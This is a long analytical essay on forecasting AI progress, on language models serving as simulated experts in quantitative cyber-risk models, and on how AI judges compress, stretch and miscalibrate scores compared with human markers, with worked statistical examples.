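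In the ordinary sense, then, the event happened. Under the Clay institute's rules it could not have happened in 2026, because the institute waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance among mathematicians. For this reason, Mayland gave it only a 2% chance by the end of 2027. A forecaster who applied those rules to 2026 should have answered almost 0%, so the 5% forecast was probably for a looser question.

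Other question wordings leave room for argument. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and about a one in four chance of a date before 2030. About 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and Daily Baltic says the mathematicians who coordinated them did not contribute as subject experts. But the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper describes the proof as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

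A question's wording can even change whether a forecast scores well or badly. Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7% and now calls that estimate "woefully off". If he was answering the FRI panel's question as Mayland reads it, the September proof cannot count before late 2028, so the 7% will probably score well.

The 5% forecast is close to the 4% a year that the prize's history suggests. This may be a coincidence, since the forecast covered only the rest of 2026 and required AI to do the work. But a forecaster who started from the 25-year record and treated recent advances in AI as weak evidence would give roughly the same number.

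### The wider record

Todd lists many other forecasts, most of which predicted slower progress than occurred. The table gives some of them. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of competitive programming. The time horizon, measured by the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% reliability.

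| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | 3 hours at the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
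| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most, so typical forecasters missed by more. The forecast that missed by the most years came from a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving an unsolved math problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054.

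Some forecasters expected faster progress than has occurred. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, by Todd's account, and events have moved at 70–90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most others were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

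Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found less one-sided results. Median forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were mostly about right, although the median for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores, so a median can be accurate even when many individual forecasters are consistently too high or too low.

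#### Could good forecasters have missed this much?

Alexander reports that some experts think there is no problem to explain. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 5% to each of 20 unrelated events should expect one to happen on average, and the chance of at least one happening is 64%. People then remember the one that happened, but few remember that Metaculus users gave AI a 1% chance of solving a Millennium Problem before July 2025 (*AI solves Millennium Problem before July 2025*, a question written by clearthis and Caracoa). A fair test of bias has to count that forecast, which did well.

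This defence works for the Millennium forecast but less well for the whole table, where all the errors are in the same direction. However, the entries are not independent. A single unexpected acceleration would have raised mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together, so the five misses may reflect one surprise. Misses in several different years would be stronger evidence. Alexander says they have occurred every year, but Epoch AI's results for 2025 do not fit that claim well.

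If the forecasters did have a bias, it may come from applying a short-term rule to long-term questions. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term questions but perhaps a bad one for long-term questions. Forecasters learn from questions that resolve within months and get almost no feedback on those that take years.

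Extending trends has limits too. People who extended straight lines on logarithmic graphs have predicted AI capabilities well, but according to Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, they did much worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, an older set of predictions whose technical claims mostly held up but whose political claims mostly didn't. In the epidemics that Merrill and colleagues simulated, following the trend was the error. Whether a forecast should shrink towards the past depends on the process being forecast, so any fixed rule will fail for some processes.

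#### AI forecasters on distant questions

AI forecasters seem to rely on the historical record when a question lies far in the future. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two commercial systems whether colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040, after philanthropists had started a project to end respiratory infections. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance, Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

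FutureSearch's system explained its forecast by listing a chain of requirements that must all be met and citing 50 years of failed vaccine efforts. It added that the goal was extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration". That condition again raises the question of which comparison class to use. If AI greatly speeds up medicine before 2040, the past 50 years are a poor guide, so the forecast should include the chance of this rather than set it aside. The close agreement between the three forecasts is weak evidence that they are right, because all three may have started from the same history.

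The two systems also gave 1% and 2.2% chances of a treaty between the United States and China that would slow down AI and verify compliance at data centres. Alexander, who writes the blog, doubted that the systems were good at such questions, but admitted that his own movement was working for the treaty. Past underestimates of AI progress are a weak reason to raise these forecasts, because a treaty is a political event, and extending recent trends has worked worst in politics.

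### Simulated experts in a risk model

Many estimates of AI risk, unlike forecasts of AI progress, will never be checked against an outcome. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want risk models to support statements such as "if a model scores above X on this benchmark, expected yearly damage exceeds $1 billion". There is little data on harm caused by AI, so the numbers have to come from judgement. Because few people are expert in both AI and the relevant danger, the researchers turn to language models, which they would first check against human experts.

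Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, the model splits it into steps, such as gaining entry and moving through the network. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the steps' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the previous step succeeded.

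They first set a baseline for a world without useful AI, using past attacks and reports from security agencies and companies, and had a cybersecurity expert review it. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones. The ransomware model had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons. Nine human experts did this for one of the nine models, in two rounds with a discussion in between.

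Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the thousands of estimates in the full set. They wrote descriptions of five experts with different backgrounds and ran the model once as each. They gave the model the baseline value and had it break the benchmark task into parts, judge their difficulty, and then give a first estimate, a range and a final estimate. They used one round because a second had not clearly improved the answers in early trials. A single human expert checked all the values for implausible ones. Finally, a simulation drew values repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

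This procedure gives the simulated experts a base rate and asks them to adjust it. If they adjusted it too little, their estimates would stay too close to the rate from before AI.

#### Close on probabilities, low on quantities

On the ransomware model, where human answers were available, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so if their figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the human figure, their estimate of yearly damage would be one-eighth of the human estimate. Human experts estimated much larger increases in total risk, in some cases more than ten times as large.

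Murray and colleagues conclude that the simulated experts may systematically underestimate risk. A forecaster who shrinks estimates too much towards the baseline would tend to give low estimates of AI's effect. But the human experts also disagreed most about quantities, and their estimates may have been too high. Without outcomes, the comparison shows only that the model's estimates were closer to the baseline than those of nine volunteers.

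The simulated experts were also inconsistent. For some factors, they gave a lower estimate when the AI could solve a harder task, although the prompt said it could solve the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model reacted to how relevant each task looked to the step in question. If so, it resembles the subjects in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, who judged by how well a description fitted and paid little attention to the numbers they were given. Murray and colleagues also suggest that the model's judgment of the tasks' difficulty may have been more accurate than their own ranking.

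They advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage.

### Scalable Delphi

The Delphi method asks experts for estimates separately, shows them an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and lets them revise. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave every role to language models, including the mediator who writes the summary. Each panel had five members, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the same model.

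Lorenz and Fritz took three published hacking benchmarks, hid one AI system's success rate, and asked a panel to estimate it from the other systems' results in a single round without a mediator. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while predicting the mean of the other systems missed by 12 to 20. Lorenz and Fritz report correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 between the panels' estimates and the benchmark results, not with experts' opinions.

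Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI system was hidden. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the system and benchmark names, the correlation fell to −0.22 on one benchmark and −0.40 on another. These negative correlations are partly a product of the test. A forecaster who knows nothing about the hidden system should predict the average of the rest. Hiding a strong system lowers that average and hiding a weak one raises it, so these forecasts would have a correlation of exactly −1 with the truth.

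A high correlation can also overstate forecasting skill. On BountyBench, a benchmark with three types of task, the overall correlation was at least 0.95 for both models, but the correlation within each type averaged 0.71. Much of the overall correlation came from knowing that some types of task are easier than others, since predicting only the average for each type already gives a correlation of 0.79.

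#### What a high correlation leaves untested

Stretching or squeezing all the estimates by the same factor does not change a correlation. Suppose five systems have true success rates of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and a panel estimates 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%. The correlation is a perfect 1, although the panel has shrunk every difference to a quarter of its size. A panel whose estimates were far too spread out could score just as well. Non-regressive prediction concerns how spread out the estimates are, so testing for it requires a calibration slope.

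Lorenz and Fritz partly answer this question for the benchmarks. They grouped the estimates into bands and compared each band's average with the actual success rate. The typical gap was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which rules out squeezing as severe as in the example. On one benchmark, CyberGym, the gap was largest where the hidden system was better than all the others, so the panel had to extrapolate beyond anything it had seen. Estimates of future AI risk usually require the same kind of extrapolation.

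The stated ranges did worse than the estimates. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. A risk model that used them that way could underestimate how often very large losses occur.

Comparisons with human experts have no such check. Lorenz and Fritz repeated an earlier study in which two human panels estimated an attacker's chance of developing malware with help from AI. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by 5.0 points on average and Claude Opus 4.1 by 12.8, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. A model that agreed with one panel would therefore disagree with the other, and it would also reproduce any bias the experts have.

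They also repeated the ransomware study by Murray and colleagues. When the AI was very capable, Claude Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases in the number of attackers and their attempts than the human experts did, while GPT-5.1's estimates were closer to the human figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates had been lower than the human experts'. In a third study, on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, both panels' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm. Simulated experts' estimates are therefore not consistently higher or lower than people's.

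The five simulated experts also vary less than their number suggests. In the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Averaging five personas therefore removes little of the error they share, and their final agreement is a poor guide to how uncertain the estimate is.

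### Small errors across many steps

Small errors in several probabilities can produce a large error in their product. Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 0.3 chance of success, so the chance of completing it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a forecaster hedges each estimate to 0.4, the product is about 1.02%, roughly four times too high.

The direction of the error depends on how likely each step is to succeed. If each step of a five-step attack has a true 0.9 chance of success, the attack succeeds 59% of the time. Hedging each step to 0.8 lowers the estimate to 33%. Hedging therefore overstates the chance of success for attacks that are unlikely to work and understates it for those that usually do.

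By this measure, even the good agreement on probabilities in the ransomware study still allows some error. If the estimate at each of five steps is 6% too high, the product is 34% too high, and 15% at each step doubles it. Errors in different directions partly cancel, but the same model plays all five experts, so a bias in it would probably shift the estimates in the same direction at each step.

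A forecaster can also go wrong by treating the steps as independent. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled, with a 0.5 chance at every step, and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average chance at the first step is 0.3, and multiplying 0.3 across five steps gives 0.24% again. But skilled attackers complete the attack about 3.1% of the time and the others almost never, so the true overall chance is about 1.6%, more than six times higher. The gap arises because attackers who pass the first step are mostly skilled, which raises the average chance at the second step to 0.43.

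An estimate of 0.4 for the second step could therefore be a hedged 0.3 or a nearly correct estimate of the step's probability after a first success. Murray and colleagues correctly ask for the probability given that the previous step succeeded, but the method works only if the forecaster, human or AI, answers that question rather than the simpler one about the step on its own.

The forecast about colds has the same structure. Its long list of requirements makes success look very unlikely if the requirements are treated as independent. But a breakthrough that made vaccines much easier to develop might also make them cheaper and more popular, so the requirements would be met together.

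### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. Alexander reports that FRI tested AI forecasters on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The systems didn't seem to fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. FRI is preparing a benchmark that should give a better measure.

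Inconsistent forecasts are easy to detect. Suppose a forecaster gives a stock market crash a 40% chance if a party wins an election and a 40% chance if it loses. The overall chance of a crash must then be 40%. If the forecaster says 30% when asked directly, at least one of the answers is wrong.

Decision-makers usually want to know the effect of one event on another, which is harder to forecast. Alexander's example is whether a win for the Democrats would hurt the economy. A bad economy might cause both the win and further economic trouble, so the probability of trouble given a win could be high even if the win did no harm. FRI is studying such questions with *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it many times to observe effects that they couldn't observe in history.

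Every estimate of what AI adds to a risk is conditional in this sense. If AI systems can solve the hardest hacking tasks, defenders probably have those systems too. A forecaster who considers all the effects of such systems may give a lower chance of a successful attack than one who changes only the attacker's tools, even if neither has misjudged the evidence.

Lorenz and Fritz found a case of a misunderstood condition in the ransomware study. In the baseline, 30% of victims pay, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. The simulated experts had to estimate the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five in each panel started from the product of the two figures, $165,000, which is the average over all victims. When they stated the condition explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability, while Claude Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times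 the median at the highest level.

A risk model that multiplied the lower figure by the chance of payment would count that chance twice and underestimate losses by 70%. The largest shortfall in quantities that Murray and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also 70%. The match may be a coincidence, but an estimate that looks too close to the baseline can come from misreading the question as well as from giving the evidence too little weight.

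## Are AI judges' scores too extreme or too close to the middle?

AI judges usually use a narrower range of scores than human markers, so they score weak work too high and strong work too low. But even a narrow range can be too wide if the judge is poor at telling good work from bad. In most cases where published figures allow a check, the scores were spread less widely than the human marks but were still too extreme as predictions of them. Judges also differ greatly in harshness, and averaging repeated scores from the same judge does not correct this.

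### Clock drawings

In one test for dementia, patients draw a clock that shows ten past eleven. In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 of these drawings from 0 (not recognizable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). Human raters had given each score to about 100 of the drawings.

The models gave too few scores of 0 and 5. Even GPT-5, the most accurate, gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Yet 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score, so the problem doesn't show up in a common measure of agreement.

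Any imperfect judge would err towards the middle to some extent, because its errors can only be too high when the correct score is 0 and too low when it is 5. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on scored drawings. GPT-5 erred towards the middle on 34.0% of drawings and the trained model on 25.6%. That difference is real but modest, but Gemini and Claude did worse than GPT-5.

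Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognize extreme drawings but avoid extreme scores. GPT-5's scores at the bottom of the scale support this. It gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but gave too few 0s. Its scores at the top of the scale don't fit the conclusion, because it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4 and to 22 that deserved a 5. A judge that merely avoided high scores would still give a 5 more often to drawings that deserved it, so GPT-5 probably could not tell these two groups apart.

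Adding 30 scored examples to the prompt, five for each score, reduced GPT-5's average error from 0.67 to 0.56 points. The share of the best drawings that got a 5 rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of the worst that got a 0 rose only from 35% to 41%. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case those terms were making the model cautious. The average error rose to 0.82, and only 5% of the best drawings got a 5.

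Drawings with extreme scores are much more common in the balanced sample than in practice. Zhang and colleagues used every drawing in their test data that had a score of 0, and these were less than 1% of the total. A judge should therefore need stronger evidence to give a 0 to an ordinary patient's drawing than to one in this sample.

### Student assignments

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, found that newer models compress marks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham universities. The standard deviation of their marks was 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks, depending on the model and university. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10 points, the models' marks differed by about 3 points on average.

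On average, the models' combined marks were 11.6 points too high for assignments that humans marked below 50, and 11.9 points too low for those marked 70 or more, which is first-class work in Britain. They were only 1.7 points too low for assignments marked 60–64. Corsi and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. Lundgren (2024) found that machine marks clustered towards the middle of the scale, and Wetzler and colleagues (2025) found that AI was more lenient than instructors on weak psychology essays and harsher on strong ones.

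Corsi and colleagues tested 27 prompts on each model. Telling the models what share of assignments usually falls in each grade band reduced the average error by about half a point for Claude and Gemini, but did not help GPT-5.4. Adding a warning that language models bunch their marks in the middle helped none of the three and made Claude slightly less accurate. Warnings in the prompt also did little to correct Qwen3-32B's forecasts.

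#### Luck in the human marks

Sorting assignments by their human marks makes compression look worse than it is, because human marks contain noise too. Corsi and colleagues cite studies in which the correlation between two human markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93. If the average mark is 64 and two markers' marks correlate at 0.6, then by the shrinkage formula, assignments that one marker gave 76 would average 64 + 0.6 × 12 = 71.2 from the other, almost 5 points lower. Noise in the human marks may therefore explain a good part of the 11.9 points, but probably not all.

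*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) avoided this problem by using English essays that two trained people had scored independently. Sunkavalli grouped the essays by the first person's score and compared the scores of 11 AI judges with the second person's. All 11 judges compressed their scores on two of the four sets of essays. There was no compression on a third set, and the pattern reversed on the fourth, which consisted of long narratives.

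The same study included 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The judges' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of essays and 216 points below them for the strongest fifth. Each essay had only one human score, so Sunkavalli treats these figures as upper limits on the compression.

### Judges that do not favour the middle

Some judges bunch their scores at the top. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) found in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* that Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B gave near-perfect marks to most mathematics answers. High marks were appropriate, because the researchers had written all the answers to be correct and the human scores ranged only from 7 to 10. But the correlations between the models' marks and the human scores were 0.00 and −0.04, so the small differences between the models' marks did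 not track the human scores. The test does not show how the models would have marked wrong answers.

In another study, the human ratings appeared to be closer to the middle than the AI judge's. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from GPT-5 mini and 47 people of how differently chatbots treated people of different sexes, races or religions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The human raters gave higher ratings than the judge where its scores were low, and slightly lower ratings where its scores were high. However, they had read only short summaries of the answers, which may have hidden some differences, and only three of the questions had a judge's score of 5.

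Staab and colleagues' result is compatible with the compression that Corsi and colleagues found. The latter averaged the machine marks at each human mark, while Staab and colleagues averaged the human ratings at each judge's score. If two sets of scores have the same spread but correlate imperfectly, whichever set the researcher averages will look compressed, so the same data can make either the judge or the humans seem to avoid the extremes.

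### Compressed scores can still be too extreme

Someone who relies on a judge knows the judge's score and wants to know the true quality. What matters, then, is how much quality changes, on average, when the judge's score changes:

slope = correlation × (spread of true quality ÷ spread of judge's scores)

A judge's scores are too extreme if their calibration slope is below 1 and too close to the middle if it is above 1.

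A judge's scores can be less spread out than human scores and still be too extreme. If they have half the human spread and a correlation of 0.4 with quality, the slope for predicting quality from the judge's score is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. When the average is 60 and the judge gives 70, the best estimate is then 68, so the judge's score is too extreme. With a correlation of 0.6, the slope would be 1.2 and the best estimate 72, so a score of 70 would be too close to the middle.

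Human marks can stand in for true quality here, as long as their errors are unrelated to the judge's scores. Noise widens the spread of the human marks but lowers their correlation with the judge's scores by the same factor, so the slope stays the same.

Published figures are enough to estimate some slopes. Corsi and colleagues report the spreads and rank correlations for a weighted average of their three models. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared Llama 3.1 70B with human scores on three collections of essays. They report quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes large disagreements most. The correlation follows from the kappa, the two spreads and the judge's average error (its bias):

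correlation = kappa × (human spread² + judge's spread² + bias²) ÷ (2 × human spread × judge's spread)

The table gives approximate results. "Short" and "full" refer to prompts without and with the detailed scoring guide.

| Judge and task | Judge's spread ÷ human spread | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, Cambridge | 0.47 | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Three models, Manchester Metropolitan | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.7 |
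| Three models, Nottingham | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Llama, overall essay score, short | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Llama, overall essay score, full | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.7 |
| Llama, grammar score, full | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.9 |

The marks were too close to the middle only at Cambridge, where the estimate of the spread comes from just 27 assignments. Llama's grammar scores resemble the first worked example, with about half the human spread and a slope below 1. Kucia and colleagues tested ten kinds of score with two prompts each. In all 20 cases, Llama's scores were less spread out than the human scores but still too extreme, since the same calculation gives slopes between 0.5 and 0.9.

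Llama's overall scores looked better by the usual measures with the full scoring guide. Kappa rose from 0.53 to 0.60, and the average error shrank from −0.39 to −0.05 points on a 1-to-6 scale. But the correlation hardly changed while the spread of the scores grew, so the slope fell. Llama scored less harshly but was no better at telling good essays from bad, and its scores exaggerated the differences between them more.

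#### Stretching the scores

Stretching compressed AI scores until they vary as much as human marks makes them too extreme unless the correlation is perfect, because the slope then equals the correlation. When Corsi and colleagues tried this, Claude's average error was 0.87 points higher than when they corrected only the average harshness, and the error of the three-model average was 1.15 points higher. At Cambridge, some stretching would help, but the right factor was about 1.4, and matching the human spread took a factor of 2.1.

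#### Marks for style

Some of the spread in a judge's scores comes from things that should not count. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw rewrote essays in informal language without changing their content and told the judges to ignore style. Llama still took off an average of 1.9 points out of 10, and Qwen took off 1.2. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, the university and measurable features of the writing together explained 39% of the variance in the combined machine marks but only 11% in the human marks. Greater sentence complexity was associated with higher machine marks but had no clear link to human marks. Such differences lower the slope because they widen the spread of scores without reflecting quality.

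### The scale and the model's favourite numbers

Judges' scores also depend on how the developer numbers the scale. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had small models rate the coherence of 1,600 summaries of news articles on a five-point scale numbered 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 or 3–7. Only the labels differed, so an ideal judge would rank the summaries the same way each time. But the rank correlation between Qwen 2.5 14B's scores and human ratings was 0.47 on the 1–5 scale and 0.31 on the 2–6 scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, it ranged from 0.26 on the 2–6 scale to 0.43 on the 3–7 scale.

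Some of the models favoured one score regardless of the summary. On the 2–6 scale, two Llama models mostly answered 4, the middle, while two smaller Qwen models tended to answer 2, the bottom. This can make the Llama models look cautious and the Qwen models look harsh.

Fujinuma reduced this bias with contrastive decoding, a method that uses a smaller model from the same family to cancel the shared preference. For each possible score, it calculates:

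log(large model's probability) − λ × log(small model's probability)

The judge then gives the score with the highest result. Suppose the large model assigns probabilities of 50% to a 4 and 40% to a 5, while the small model assigns them 64% and 16%. With λ = 0.5, the method divides each of the large model's probabilities by the square root of the small model's. The results are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for the 4 and 0.4 ÷ 0.4 = 1 for the 5. The judge answers 5 because the small model's much higher probability for the 4 counts against that score.

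Across the four scales, this raised the average rank correlation of Qwen 2.5 14B from 0.392 to 0.438 (11.7%). Most of the gain came from the unusual scales. On the 1–5 scale the correlation barely changed, from 0.468 to 0.470, so a developer who uses that scale might gain little. The method also depends on the second model. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the 3-billion one, the correlation on the 1–5 scale fell to 0.282. Fujinuma tested no model with more than 14 billion parameters.

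### The likeliest score and the expected score

A language model assigns a probability to each possible score, but developers often keep only the most likely score. Suppose the probabilities are 10% for a 2, 20% for a 3, 30% for a 4 and 40% for a 5. The most likely score is 5, but the expected score, which weights each score by its probability, is 4.0. Reporting the 5 ignores the 60% probability that the model gave to lower scores, which makes the judgement too extreme.

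Reporting the most likely score can also cause compression. If one essay has a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another has a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 2, both get a 3, even though their expected scores are 3.4 and 2.6.

*Regression Aware Inference with LLMs* (2024) proposed correcting scores by sampling several answers from the model and combining them into one, using the mean to minimize squared error or the median to minimize absolute error. If the model's probabilities are correct, regressing true scores on its expected scores gives a slope of exactly 1, so the expected scores need no further shrinking. The expected scores will be wrong, however, if the model's probabilities are wrong.

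Corsi and colleagues provide a rough comparison of expected and likeliest scores. One of their methods added up the probabilities that three models gave each mark and chose the mark with the highest total. Its typical error was 9.5 points, against 9.3 for a simple average of the models' final marks. The difference is small, and this is not a clean test because the average didn't use the models' probabilities.

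### Harsh and lenient judges

Two judges can agree equally well with human rankings and still give very different scores. Sunkavalli audited AI scoring of Brazilian essays, fixing the main hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored each essay three times, and their correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. But on the 1,000-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays an average of 30 points higher than humans did, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them an average of 189 points lower.

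Correlation cannot detect differences in harshness, because taking 200 points off every score leaves it unchanged. Trained human raters differ much less. On the English essays, the two people's average scores differed by no more than about 1% of the scale, while the harshest and most lenient AI judges were 15–33% apart. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with only two people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of harshness was still 8 to 15 times as large among the AI judges.

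Updates also changed how harsh the judges were. The table shows how much the average score changed between versions on the same Brazilian essays.

| Earlier version | Later version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

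All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its average score fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. Agreement with human scores, measured by kappa, also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change harshness but not agreement.

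#### Why averaging does not help

Averaging several scores from one judge makes the result more stable but doesn't correct the judge's harshness. In Sunkavalli's data, differences between repeated scores for the same essay accounted for only 7.8% of the total variance. The judges' overall harshness accounted for 16.7%, and disagreements between judges about particular essays for another 14.3%. Averaging more repeats reduces only the 7.8%. If a judge is 189 points too harsh, its average after a hundred repeats will look very precise but still be about 189 points too low.

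Repeated scores can also agree for technical reasons, and this kind of agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate. At a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always gives its most likely answer, one judge returned identical scores every time.

### Calibrating a judge to human marks

A small set of human-marked essays can be enough to correct much of a judge's harshness. After the planned analysis, Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays by fitting corrections on 10, 30 or 100 of them and applying the corrections to others. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) across the 12 judges.

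| Correction | Essays with human marks | Typical error in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Shift all scores by the average error | 10 | 167 |
| Shift all scores by the average error | 30 | 162 |
| Shift all scores by the average error | 100 | 160 |
| Shift and rescale | 100 | 154 |
| Match the whole distribution of human marks | 100 | 178 |

The human scores had a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would have produced a typical error of about 180 points. Before calibration, the judges were less accurate than that on average. Thirty human-marked essays were enough to get most of the improvement from calibration. But one harsh judge, Nova Lite, still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of a 600-point pass mark after a shift based on 100 essays.

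Sunkavalli attributes the poor result of matching the whole distribution to overfitting, but the slope test provides a simpler explanation. Matching gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human ones, which makes them less accurate than scores that stay compressed. With the judges' average correlation of about 0.515, the typical error after matching should be 180 × √(2 × (1 − 0.515)), or about 177 points, almost exactly the observed figure. The best possible shift and rescaling should give 180 × √(1 − 0.515²), or about 154, which Sunkavalli also found.

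Estimating the slope takes more essays than estimating the average harshness. If the true slope is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the slope is about 0.26 with 30 essays and 0.14 with 100. Thirty essays are too few to tell reliably whether a judge's scores need shrinking or stretching, so it is safer to correct only the average harshness.

A large average error can be detected with few essays. Kucia and colleagues calculated how many essays it took to establish that a judge was too harsh or too lenient. On one collection, where most models were very harsh, five essays were usually enough. On another, detecting the error of Llama 3.1 70B with the full scoring guide took between 515 and 1,460 essays, but that error averaged only 0.05 points on a scale of 1 to 6, too small to matter for most purposes.

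A correction made for one task may not work for another. When Sunkavalli asked the judges for one overall score instead of five separate ones on the same Brazilian essays, their harshness shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores, and not always in the same direction. The human-marked essays used for the correction should therefore come from the same task and be marked with the same scoring guide.

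Each new version of a model needs its own correction. Scoring the same 20 essays with both the old and new versions would have detected four of the five changes in the table at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points in Claude Opus, would have taken about 100 essays to detect.

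## What does an AI judge's verdict show when failures are rare?

When failures are rare, most of an AI judge's flags can be false even if its verdicts are right 95% of the time. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can still estimate how often failures occur, but the estimate takes a lot of human checking, and a small mistake in the error rates can make it badly wrong. No published test seems to measure whether judges adjust their verdicts correctly when failures become rarer.

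### Why most flags can be false

A judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, rather than the graded scores discussed in the last section, can miss a failure or flag an acceptable output. Its sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs it does not flag. Its false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable outputs it flags, is therefore 1 minus its specificity.

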